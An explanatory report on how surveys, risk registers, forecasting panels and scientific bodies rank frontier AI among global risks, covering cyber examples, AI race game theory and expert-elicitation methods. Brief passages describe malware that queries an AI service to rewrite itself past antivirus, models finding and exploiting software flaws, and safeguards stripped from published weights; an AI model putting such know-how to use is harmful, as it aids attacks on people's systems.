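# How international expert forums and scientific bodies rank frontier AI among global risks

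## What is frontier AI, and who decides which global risks deserve attention?

Several kinds of organisation publish judgements about which global risks deserve the most attention. Academics and executives answer surveys, civil servants keep registers of possible disasters, forecasters estimate the probability of future events, scientists review the evidence, and diplomats negotiate declarations. These exercises have long covered war, pandemics and climate change. Artificial intelligence (AI) got its own summit in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England, and by the end of 2026 the United Nations had a standing scientific panel on AI. People disagree about how high AI should rank, partly because they hold different views about AI and partly because the rankings measure different things.

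### What the term covers

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. A system that drafts a contract, translates it and writes software to file it qualifies, while a program that only plays chess does not. Other cases are less clear. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written at the request of governments, also counts models such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can apply such models to many other problems in biology.

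Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those about to follow them. Governments agreed on a similar definition at the 2023 summit. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the frontier as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", plus some narrow, single-purpose AI that could cause comparable harm. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the category changes as AI improves. The models that worried ministers in November 2023 are no longer in it, and two rankings of "frontier AI" made a year apart concern different systems.

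In late 2026 a frontier system often works as an agent, pursuing a goal on a computer by itself until it succeeds or stops. Given a fault report, an agent can work without supervision to read through the code, find the cause, write a repair, run the tests and correct some of its own mistakes. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year later the leading systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same ability to find faults can also be used to break into systems.

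### One danger, studied four ways

AI-assisted cyberattacks are a useful case because people have studied them through horizon scanning, forecasting, risk assessment and scientific assessment, and each method produced a different kind of answer.

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities that current policy does not yet cover. British officials use a definition from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day, repeated in the Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2022), under which the search looks beyond the current parliamentary term. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, call open-ended scanning "exploratory" and scanning that follows a known concern "issue-centred". An exploratory scan is meant to catch oddities like one that Bengio and colleagues describe. Security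 researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs and has the service write new code to evade antivirus software. For now, the company that hosts the AI can disrupt such an attack by suspending the attacker's account. An issue-centred scan would then watch for AI models small enough to be carried inside the malware, which would remove that weakness. Scanners do not have to estimate the probability of any of this. They produce a list of things to investigate and accept that many of them will come to nothing.

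Forecasting requires a question precise enough to settle later. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025 with a deadline of 1 July 2026. For a "yes", an attack had to make substantial use of AI, be credibly attributed to a state or a state-linked group, and cause real disruption to critical infrastructure in one of 19 named countries, such as an outage of two hours or losses above $1 million. The 67 participants' final combined forecast was 4%, and the organisers recorded that no such attack had happened.

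The crowd's forecast leaned the right way, but this is a weak test of its skill, because "no" would still have been by far the most likely outcome if the true chance of a "yes" had been 15%. The question's precise wording also excluded some AI-assisted attacks. An attack by a criminal gang without state backing would not have counted, nor would one that blacked out Warsaw, because Poland was not on the list.

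Risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, usually so that people can prepare for it. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says AI will "almost certainly" continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective. It also reports "a realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences do not keep up. Each quoted phrase stands for a fixed range of probability.

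A risk register, an official list of risks scored for likelihood and impact, applies the same thinking to particular scenarios. In July 2026 the British government added a scenario in which an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and plants destructive malware. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, officials put its likelihood at 5–25% and its impact at "moderate", a level that allows for up to 200 deaths. This does not conflict with RAND's lower figure of 4%, because the British scenario requires neither AI nor a foreign state, and officials score malicious risks over two years, while RAND's forecasters considered about six months.

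A scientific assessment is a review by appointed experts of what existing research shows, where it disagrees and what is unknown. In their assessment of cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues report a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in real software. They also report a developer's finding that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. However, they note that attack numbers may be rising either because of AI or because defenders have become better at noticing attacks, and they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks*, a rapid consultation by the American National Academies, reports that specialists expected attackers to have the advantage in the near term. A review of published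 research inevitably lags behind events, and with AI a few months' delay can matter.

### Who does the ranking

The oldest of the relevant bodies run surveys and registers. A risk perception survey ranks risks by what respondents believe about them, not by measured frequency or loss. The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, questioned more than 1,300 people from universities, business, governments, international organisations and civil society about 33 risks for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The Forum publishes a ranking every year, which nobody is required to act on.

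A national risk register carries more weight in its own country but has no authority outside it. Civil servants write it, and outside specialists challenge their judgements. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment, and emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups use it to decide what to prepare for.

Forecasting panels recruit people for their knowledge or their record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes from one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments). These panels produce probabilities with written reasons. They have no formal power, but others use their forecasts. Bengio and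 colleagues, for example, used forecasts developed with the same institute.

Governments or international bodies nominate or appoint researchers to scientific panels. These researchers write assessments, which give them the power to establish what counts as agreed fact before politicians begin their discussions. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the main example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel). Its 40 members come from academia, companies, civil society, government and international organisations, as Minkara notes for the UN's information centre in Washington, and they must produce one report a year.

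That report goes to a political forum, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up. Governments are the main actors in political forums, though companies and campaigners often attend. These forums produce declarations, agendas and occasionally commitments. They have the most formal power because governments can pass laws, but governments seldom use them to bind one another. At Bletchley, the participants "resolved" and "affirmed" a good deal but took on no enforceable duties. When a state does act, it may well do so alone. The Forecasting Research Institute records that on 12 June 2026 the United States did this by issuing an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic.

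Experts from different countries also meet in unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call track two, where they speak for themselves. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. Track two meetings usually end in a joint statement. The participants cannot commit any government to it, but they can discuss subjects that an official delegation would need permission to raise.

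These bodies borrow from one another, and some people are involved in several of them. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also signed the message that accompanied the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Agreement among a survey, a forecasting panel and a scientific review is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no sources or people.

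### From Bletchley to the end of 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: AI summit, Seoul.
- 22 September 2024: UN Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact annexed.
- January 2025: first *International AI Safety Report*.
- February 2025: AI summit, Paris.
- 26 August 2025: UN resolution on the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- 14 January 2026: *Global Risks Report 2026*.
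- February 2026: second *International AI Safety Report*; AI Impact Summit, India.
- 12 February 2026: start of the UN Scientific Panel's first three-year term.
- 1 July 2026: the UN Scientific Panel's *Preliminary Report*.
- 6–7 July 2026: first Global Dialogue, Geneva.
- 14 July 2026: the UK's *National Risk Register 2026*.

The next Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

### What "priority" can mean

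Calling AI a top priority can mean that the risk is severe, that it is urgent, or that more attention would do a lot of good. People easily confuse these claims, but a risk can rate high on one measure and low on another.

How bad a risk is depends on the size of the harm and its probability, but not every ranking asks about both. The World Economic Forum's respondents judge likely impact, while British officials score impact and likelihood separately. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm on a world scale, but each study sets its own threshold for "global" or "catastrophic". The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population. It also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A forecaster could, without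 contradiction, think this smaller event nearly certain and the 10% catastrophe nearly impossible. For the World Economic Forum, a "global risk" need only damage "a significant proportion" of the world's economy, population or natural resources, and the Forum gives no figure. In the British register, "catastrophic" is the highest level on a national scale, and a long power cut can reach it.

A risk is urgent if delaying action would make the harm worse or harder to prevent. A harm decades away can be urgent if the decisions that determine it must be made now, and a harm expected next year may not be if acting sooner wouldn't change it. The World Economic Forum asks about severity over one, two and ten years, which shows when respondents expect the damage but not when it will be too late to prevent it. With AI, the dispute is over that deadline. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence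 dilemma" in which policymakers must either act before the evidence is clear, and risk useless or harmful rules, or wait until it may be too late. The UN Scientific Panel describes the same dilemma. The dilemma gives some reason for urgency even to people who think the worst outcomes are improbable.

The value of giving a risk more attention depends on how much others are already doing and whether extra effort would change anything. A future pandemic ranks near the top of the British register, but Britain already plans for one extensively, so another official or million pounds might achieve more on a lesser danger that nobody is watching. Bengio and colleagues find that known spending on society's ability to withstand AI-related shocks is small compared with investment in the technology, which in 2024 included $33.9 billion of private money for generative AI alone. That suggests there is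 room for more spending on resilience. But they also find little evidence so far on which protective measures work, so it is hard to say what more money would achieve. The World Economic Forum asks its survey respondents which approaches could do most to reduce global risks, but not where additional effort would do the most good.

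## Why is advanced AI treated as a global problem that cuts across other issues?

Countries regulate most dangerous products on their own, so people who want international bodies to spend time on AI have to explain what makes it different. They mostly rely on four arguments: AI's effects cross borders, AI changes the size of other risks, its developers are racing one another, and a few countries control it. These arguments are independent, so someone who thinks the talk of racing is exaggerated can still accept that a cyberattack from abroad is hard to stop with domestic law.

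### Effects cross borders and laws mostly don't

A company in California can offer an AI model over the internet to almost anyone. A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download a copy and run it privately. Either way, a model built in one country can help or harm people in another. A government's laws mostly bind people and companies within its territory. When the harm starts abroad, the victims' government may have no power over the attacker or the developer, and the developer's government may have little reason to act. So governments need one another's help to protect their own citizens.

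AI's benefits also cross borders. The UN Scientific Panel reports that more than 3 million researchers use AlphaFold's predicted protein structures. It also finds that some countries' AI laws contradict one another, which makes it more expensive to offer a useful product in several countries.

The best objection to treating advanced AI as a global problem is that national regulation can handle most of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). If a country lets its hospitals use unsafe AI, most of the injured patients will be its own, so its government has a good reason to regulate without waiting for a treaty. They draw a comparison with nuclear technology, where countries raced to build weapons but not unsafe power stations, because the people living nearby would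 have suffered. Narayanan and Kapoor also count 700 AI-related bills in American state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which passed. The rules of a large market can also apply to foreign companies. A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the European Union will have to report serious incidents there, wherever its head office is.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems right about accidents with ordinary products, but it does not cover deliberate attacks. They acknowledge this, leaving foreign cyberattacks out of this part of the argument and military AI out of the essay altogether. The comparison with nuclear power is also less reassuring than it looks, because fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 led to restrictions on sheep farms in Wales. Controlling a market also does little about published weights, since a government can stop a company from selling a model but can't recall a file that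 people have already copied. The case for international rules is therefore strongest for misuse, military systems and accidents large enough to cross borders, while national regulators can handle much of the rest.

### AI changes the size of other risks

General-purpose AI supplies skills, and people can use the same skill for very different ends. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example of a system that helps a researcher analyse biological data and may also make harmful experiments easier. A shortage of skill partly limits many existing dangers, so if AI makes skill easy to obtain, those dangers can grow even when the AI works exactly as its developer intended. The World Economic Forum adds that the damage can then spread from one field to another, for instance from lost jobs to political extremism. An organisation that studies each danger separately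 could underestimate the risk from AI each time.

How much AI changes another risk depends on which steps it makes easier. A biological attacker has to learn what to make, obtain materials and equipment, do laboratory work that depends on unwritten know-how, and release the result. AI helps most clearly with the learning. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons, which is weaker evidence than a finding that the models do provide such help. The later steps remain difficult, and in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to make them harder still, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material.

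AI already does more of the work in cyberattacks, where an attacker has to find a software flaw, turn it into a working attack, get in and do damage. The UN Scientific Panel describes an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. In the Linux kernel, the core software on most of the world's servers, a model turned publicly known flaws into reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control. Defenders can also use this skill. After the makers of the Firefox browser began using advanced models to look for security bugs, they fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

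Public information is at risk because AI can hold millions of persuasive conversations at once. The panel cites research in which additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive and false claims were as persuasive as true ones. Someone who wants to mislead voters can train a model this way, give it a target audience and let social media algorithms spread the results. Once people know that convincing fakes exist and stop trusting evidence, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake without using any AI.

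AI's energy use can harm the environment and public health even when no one misuses the technology. As more people use AI, companies build more data centres, which consume electricity and water, and power generation adds to air pollution and greenhouse gas emissions. The World Economic Forum cites an estimate that pollution linked to AI infrastructure could impose health costs of more than $20 billion a year in the United States by 2028. More efficient chips may not solve this, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it.

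### The view of AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, which also changed almost everything but has no world body for its risks. By "normal" they mean that even an important invention affects society only after people turn it into products and organisations learn to use them, which takes decades. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned the buildings around the motors. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

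If change is this slow, the existing regulators of medicine, aviation and finance have time to adapt, and they know their fields better than a general AI authority would. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences close to where the harm happens. For example, they would rather fight fraudulent emails with better filters than with a model that refuses to write persuasive messages, because the model lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief.

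One reply is that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt, which Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in 2026. They wrote that their argument about misuse had always rested on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, not on slow adoption. They also wrote that schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences face real danger. They propose building resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think restrictions on AI models can gain a few months at most, because models with published weights are only months behind the best closed ones.

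*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the original essay, makes a different objection, that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, they may not keep resembling those of earlier technologies. The logic is fair, but it gives no reason to expect a break. AI progress since 2025 gives some. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that unreliability was a major barrier to useful agents, but agents now often manage day-long software jobs. The UN Scientific Panel notes reports that AI developers use AI to write 75% of their new code, so adoption in at least one industry has taken only a few years. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who adopted their view after a disappointing model had misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute it. Only rapid change in hospitals, courts and factories would do so, and the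 economic evidence there is mixed. The panel cites Danish data showing almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

Regulation by sector also does not fully cover general-purpose AI. A program built to diagnose one disease fits existing medical rules, but a chatbot is not a medical product, even though about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. The same chatbot gives legal and financial advice, and a flaw in it can affect all these uses. Someone therefore has to examine the model itself, which is not the job of any medical or financial regulator.

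The normal-technology view is most convincing on energy, where planners and electricity regulators already have most of the powers they need, and least convincing on cyberattacks. Even on cyberattacks, the disagreement is partly about what countries should cooperate on, because Narayanan and Kapoor support more international cooperation however AI develops.

### Why states might race when both would prefer caution

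The argument about racing assumes that a lead in AI is valuable, that caution slows development, and that some of the harm from carelessness falls on others. A small example shows how these conditions can produce a result that nobody wants.

Suppose states A and B each choose between developing AI cautiously and going fast. Safe progress is worth 3 to each. If only one goes fast, it takes the lead and gains 2, while its rival loses 2. Each fast programme also creates a risk of a serious accident, which lowers both states' payoffs by 1. If both go fast, neither takes the lead and both bear the risk from two programmes. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

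| | B is cautious | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model of an AI race, two states each choose to develop AI cautiously or quickly. Each gets 3 if both are cautious and 1 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 1, even though both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios about AI safety, classifies races for more capable AI as one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a similar result by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a state that pauses alone always loses security. The formula leaves out the harm from an accident, so it could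 hardly have produced a different result.

Verification changes the outcome if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. Suppose the two states agree to be cautious, inspectors detect half of all cheating, and a state that gets caught loses 3, perhaps through trade sanctions. Speeding up against a cautious rival is now worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. With the same inspectors, any penalty below 2 would be too small to deter cheating.

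Repeated play can help even without a formal penalty. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, and each state stays cautious until the other speeds up, then speeds up permanently. If both stay cautious, each earns 3 a round for five rounds on average, or 15. A state that cheats at the start earns 4, then 1 a round for four more rounds on average, or 8. With these payoffs, caution can last if the chance of another round is at least one in three. Each state must still be able to see what the other is doing. And if the winner of an AI race could gain a permanent advantage, there might be no later round in which to punish cheating.

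Real people seem to respond closely to what their rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted that players would be safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result came from exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in only one of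 the two fullest models. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when an accident would harm both sides.

### Is the race overstated?

One reason to doubt that the race is unavoidable is that the assumed payoffs may be wrong. In the example, going fast is the better choice because a lead adds 2 to a state's payoff and the risk from its own fast programme subtracts only 1. If that risk subtracted 3, caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

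*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explores this possibility with a fuller model. Two states decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they are less worried and neither has much of a lead, both race. Under some conditions between these cases, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and would race otherwise. Being able to see that the rival has paused may then be enough for both to pause, without any sanctions. The model also allows for a situation in which the leader pauses and the state behind keeps going in the hope of overtaking it.

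This is a useful correction to the idea that self-interest always favours racing, but it does not show that governments are ready to pause. Roussel and colleagues say the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. They expect it to grow as people worry more about losing control of AI, and they cite opinion polls and open letters as evidence that this worry is increasing. Such polls and letters are weak evidence of what the American and Chinese governments privately believe. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

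Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the race for a different reason. Companies in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking have often cut corners on safety to beat competitors, and regulation ended those races by making companies bear the cost of their carelessness. They think something similar happened with self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Among countries, Narayanan and Kapoor see a lot of rhetoric about building the best model but no rush to deploy AI haphazardly.

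This is hard to apply to states because nobody can revoke a state's licence. Military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor set aside, is also where a race is most plausible. The World Economic Forum says that major powers are rushing to bring AI into their armed forces because each fears that a rival will do so first, though the passage gives no example of a military that skipped safety tests to keep up. The argument about racing is therefore fairly strong for weapons and frontier development, but weak for hospitals and cars. The choice between sanctions, inspections and reassurance depends on which kind of strategic game the states are in. People who insist that a race is inevitable may help to start one that trust could have prevented.

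### A few countries build it and everyone lives with it

The remaining argument is partly about fairness. A few companies in two countries build almost all frontier AI, and they decide what safeguards it has and who may use it. The effects reach people everywhere, most of whom can't vote in either country and have no regulator able to inspect the models. If people should have some say in decisions that seriously affect them, they need an international forum where they can be heard.

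AI development is concentrated in a few countries and companies. According to the UN Scientific Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. The gap between the United States and China is smaller for notable AI models: American institutions produced 59 that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of these models. In some parts of the supply chain, one company holds at least 80% of the world market. ASML does so for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC for making those chips and NVIDIA for designing AI chips. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, therefore have more influence than their own computing power would suggest.

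The UN's trade and development body counts 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. AI affects these countries all the same. When developers gave selected organisations early access to models that were unusually good at finding software flaws, banks and power companies elsewhere were running much of the same software without that help. Access can also end suddenly, as it did for foreign users of two Anthropic models when the US issued a directive in June 2026.

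However, a country can arguably control how people use a technology without building it. Most countries don't make airliners, but they still decide which ones may land there. Models with published weights also give countries that don't build their own AI an alternative to American services, and if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the gap, that alternative is only a few months behind. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that international limits on who may build powerful AI would leave even fewer companies in control of it.

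The UN Scientific Panel agrees that publishing a model's weights has advantages. A country can adapt the model to its own language, keep sensitive data at home and continue using the model whatever the developer does. But the country still needs computing power and trained staff, which many countries lack, and it has no say in how the next model is built. Wider access also makes harm across borders harder to prevent, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model.

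Concentration also helps anyone seeking a deal, because an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 90% of the leading computing power. Slowing an AI race may therefore not require a global forum. The concentration figures are instead a reason to give other countries information, some capacity to test models and a chance to object.

### If AI helps someone make a pathogen, is that an AI risk?

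If AI changes many other risks, anyone who ranks them has to decide whether to count the overlapping ones under AI or separately. Bengio and colleagues list biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as risks from the malicious use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online and the same defences work with or without AI. Both approaches are defensible, but they lead to very different rankings.

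In an invented example, a group of experts expects five risks to cause 160 units of harm over the next decade: 60 from biological threats, 40 from extreme weather, 30 from cyberattacks, 20 from false information and 10 from AI systems going wrong on their own. AI also plays some part in 25 units of the biological harm, 15 of the cyber harm and 10 of the harm from false information. The experts could count each harm under its type, or count everything involving AI under AI. They could also attribute to AI only the harm that would not have happened without it, which they judge to be 10 units of the biological harm, 5 of the cyber harm and 5 of the harm from false information.

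| Risk | By type of harm | Everything involving AI under AI | Only what AI adds under AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 60 | 35 | 50 |
| Extreme weather | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| False information | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| AI | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| **Rank of AI** | **5th** | **1st** | **3rd** |

AI moves from last place to first, although the experts' views haven't changed and each column still adds up to 160. If they counted the overlap under both headings, the total would rise to 210, 50 more than the harm they expect. Counting only the harm AI adds is the most sensible of these methods for deciding how much to worry about AI. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to judge whether an attacker would have succeeded without AI. Forecasters can ask experts directly what share of the total risk is due to AI, but this requires the same judgement.

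The overlap between AI and other issues affects how AI is ranked. The World Economic Forum lists "adverse outcomes of AI" separately from misinformation and cyber insecurity. Its respondents ranked misinformation 2nd, cyber insecurity 6th and AI 30th over a two-year horizon. Someone very worried about AI-generated propaganda could have contributed to all three positions. AI's rank therefore doesn't measure how worried respondents were about everything AI might do. Adding the three risks together would overstate that worry, since propaganda and hacking are both older than AI. The Forum also treats "technological acceleration" as a background force that affects the speed and spread of other risks, so it leaves this out of the ranking.

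The heading a risk is listed under can also determine who acts on it. A health ministry that treats AI-assisted pathogens as a biological problem will probably screen orders for dangerous material and may never examine what the AI models can do. An AI regulator is likely to test the models, but those tests won't stop an attacker who uses a textbook instead of AI.

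## How do experts turn many opinions into a ranking?

If an organiser asks 26 specialists to name the biggest dangers in their field, they will give about 26 different lists. To produce one ranking, the organiser has to decide who may propose risks, what people score them on, whether they may talk before scoring, and how to combine the scores. Any of these decisions can move a risk several places. So can the choice to classify an AI-designed pathogen under AI or under biology.

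### From an open call to a short list

Conservation scientists have run a horizon scan every year since 2009 and publish the whole procedure, so theirs is a good example. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes how 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers produced the latest list.

1. Each participant submitted two to five issues from their own reading or from contacts. Between them they consulted about 700 people and sent in 96 issues.
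2. The organisers removed six issues about current shifts in funding and merged duplicates, which left a long list of 88.
3. Working alone, each participant gave every issue a score from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and its likely impact on biodiversity over the next 5–10 years. The organisers sent the list out in three different orders, so that tired scorers would not all neglect the same issues. They then converted the scores into ranks.
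4. The organisers cut the list to 35. Three high-ranking issues were too familiar, because more than 55% of participants had heard of them. Participants could argue for a familiar or low-ranking issue, and one survived that way.
5. Each participant researched four or five issues that somebody else had proposed. At a workshop in September 2025 the group debated all 35, scoring each one again straight after its discussion.
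6. The 15 issues with the best median ranks became the published list.

The novelty rule kept governments' recent record cuts to science and conservation funding off the list because everybody already knew about them. A danger's absence from a horizon scan may therefore mean that it is well known, so the absence isn't evidence of low priority.

AI shows how hard it is to judge the accuracy of such a scan afterwards. The 2016 edition listed artificial superintelligence. Ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues mostly discuss software that identifies species and sorts recordings, which is useful but far from superintelligence. Whether the 2016 entry counts as correct depends on how generously one reads it. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes the purpose of the exercise as preparedness more than accuracy, and by that standard an early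 warning can be worth having even if the details turn out wrong.

Other horizon scans have changed some of the steps. In Kemp, Adam and colleagues' *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, 38 participants scored 83 issues from 0 to 1,000, and the organisers corrected for differences in how widely people spread their scores. They subtracted each person's average from each of that person's scores, then divided the result by the person's standard deviation, a measure of spread. A score of 700 becomes +2 if the person's average is 600 and their standard deviation is 50, but +1 if their average is 500 and their standard deviation is 200.

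Kemp and colleagues also worried that groups overlook unlikely events with large effects. They asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, without telling the rest. Four of the nine issues these two proposed reached the final list of 20, compared with about a quarter of all proposed issues. Ordinary participants may be holding back their stranger ideas, though two people are too few to prove much. The organisers left the final list unranked because they did not want small differences in score to look like precise forecasts.

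### Delphi and IDEA

Both scans descend from the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in repeated anonymous rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation designed it in the 1950s to draw on a committee's knowledge without its politics. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classical version. In the first round, panellists list the issues they think matter. A facilitator turns these into a questionnaire, which the panellists answer with numbers. The facilitator then sends back the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and may ask anyone outside that range to explain why, still anonymously. The rounds continue until the answers change little, usually after about three, and the mean or median of the last round becomes the group's answer.

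Anonymity lets junior researchers contradict famous ones, who can then back down without losing face. The panelists don't have to agree. If they are still split into two camps at the end, extra rounds would only pressure one camp into giving in.

Kemp and colleagues used a newer, related method for their scan, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Participants investigate a question, answer it privately, see how their answers compare with the others', discuss the reasons, and give a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the facilitator does not push for consensus.

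Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on the Great Barrier Reef, where they could soon check the answers against monitoring data. They asked 76 people to estimate quantities such as water temperature and starfish numbers. Each person gave a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. The researchers then stretched or shrank every interval to 80% confidence so that people could compare them. For example, someone with a best estimate of 10 who is 60% sure that the truth lies between 6 and 14 gets new bounds of about 4.7 and 15.3.

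The discussion corrected a large error on the first question, which asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on each two-minute tow across a reef. One participant had answered 60, apparently after confusing the starfish count with coral cover, and changed it to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14, and in a group of ten, a single answer of 60 would bring the average to at least 6.

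### Do discussion and rescoring make the answers better?

Averaging a group's answers improves accuracy more reliably than anything else. In the reef study, six of the eight groups ended up more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. Groups of five to nine people did as well as the pooled answers of all 58 people who finished the study. Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy, so an organiser could not have improved accuracy by picking the most senior person.

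Letting participants revise their estimates after discussion also helped, though less. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. But when a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. Hemming and colleagues also had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the discussion and how much from answering again.

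In studies with comparison groups, Delphi has usually done better than the usual alternatives. Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which it beat the average of people who never interacted, two in which it did worse and two ties. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies, did worse in one and tied in one. However, many of these studies used students, and some asked them trivia such as the diameter of Jupiter.

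The feedback a facilitator gives panellists between rounds seems to matter a good deal. Some experiments compared panellists who saw the group's average with panellists who just answered again, and found that seeing the average didn't help or made the answers worse. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright found the biggest gains among people who saw other panellists' reasons and no averages. These people changed their answers less often, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. Decades earlier, RAND researchers Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) had similarly found, in *The Delphi Method, IV*, that more detailed statistics about the group's answers did not help, while adding one relevant fact did.

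Sharing good reasons may not improve a group's judgments. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) showed people forecasts and arguments from a two-to-one majority that disagreed with them. Few people changed their minds, and larger groups did not produce better revisions. The researchers also warned that more persuasive arguments need not lead to more accurate forecasts.

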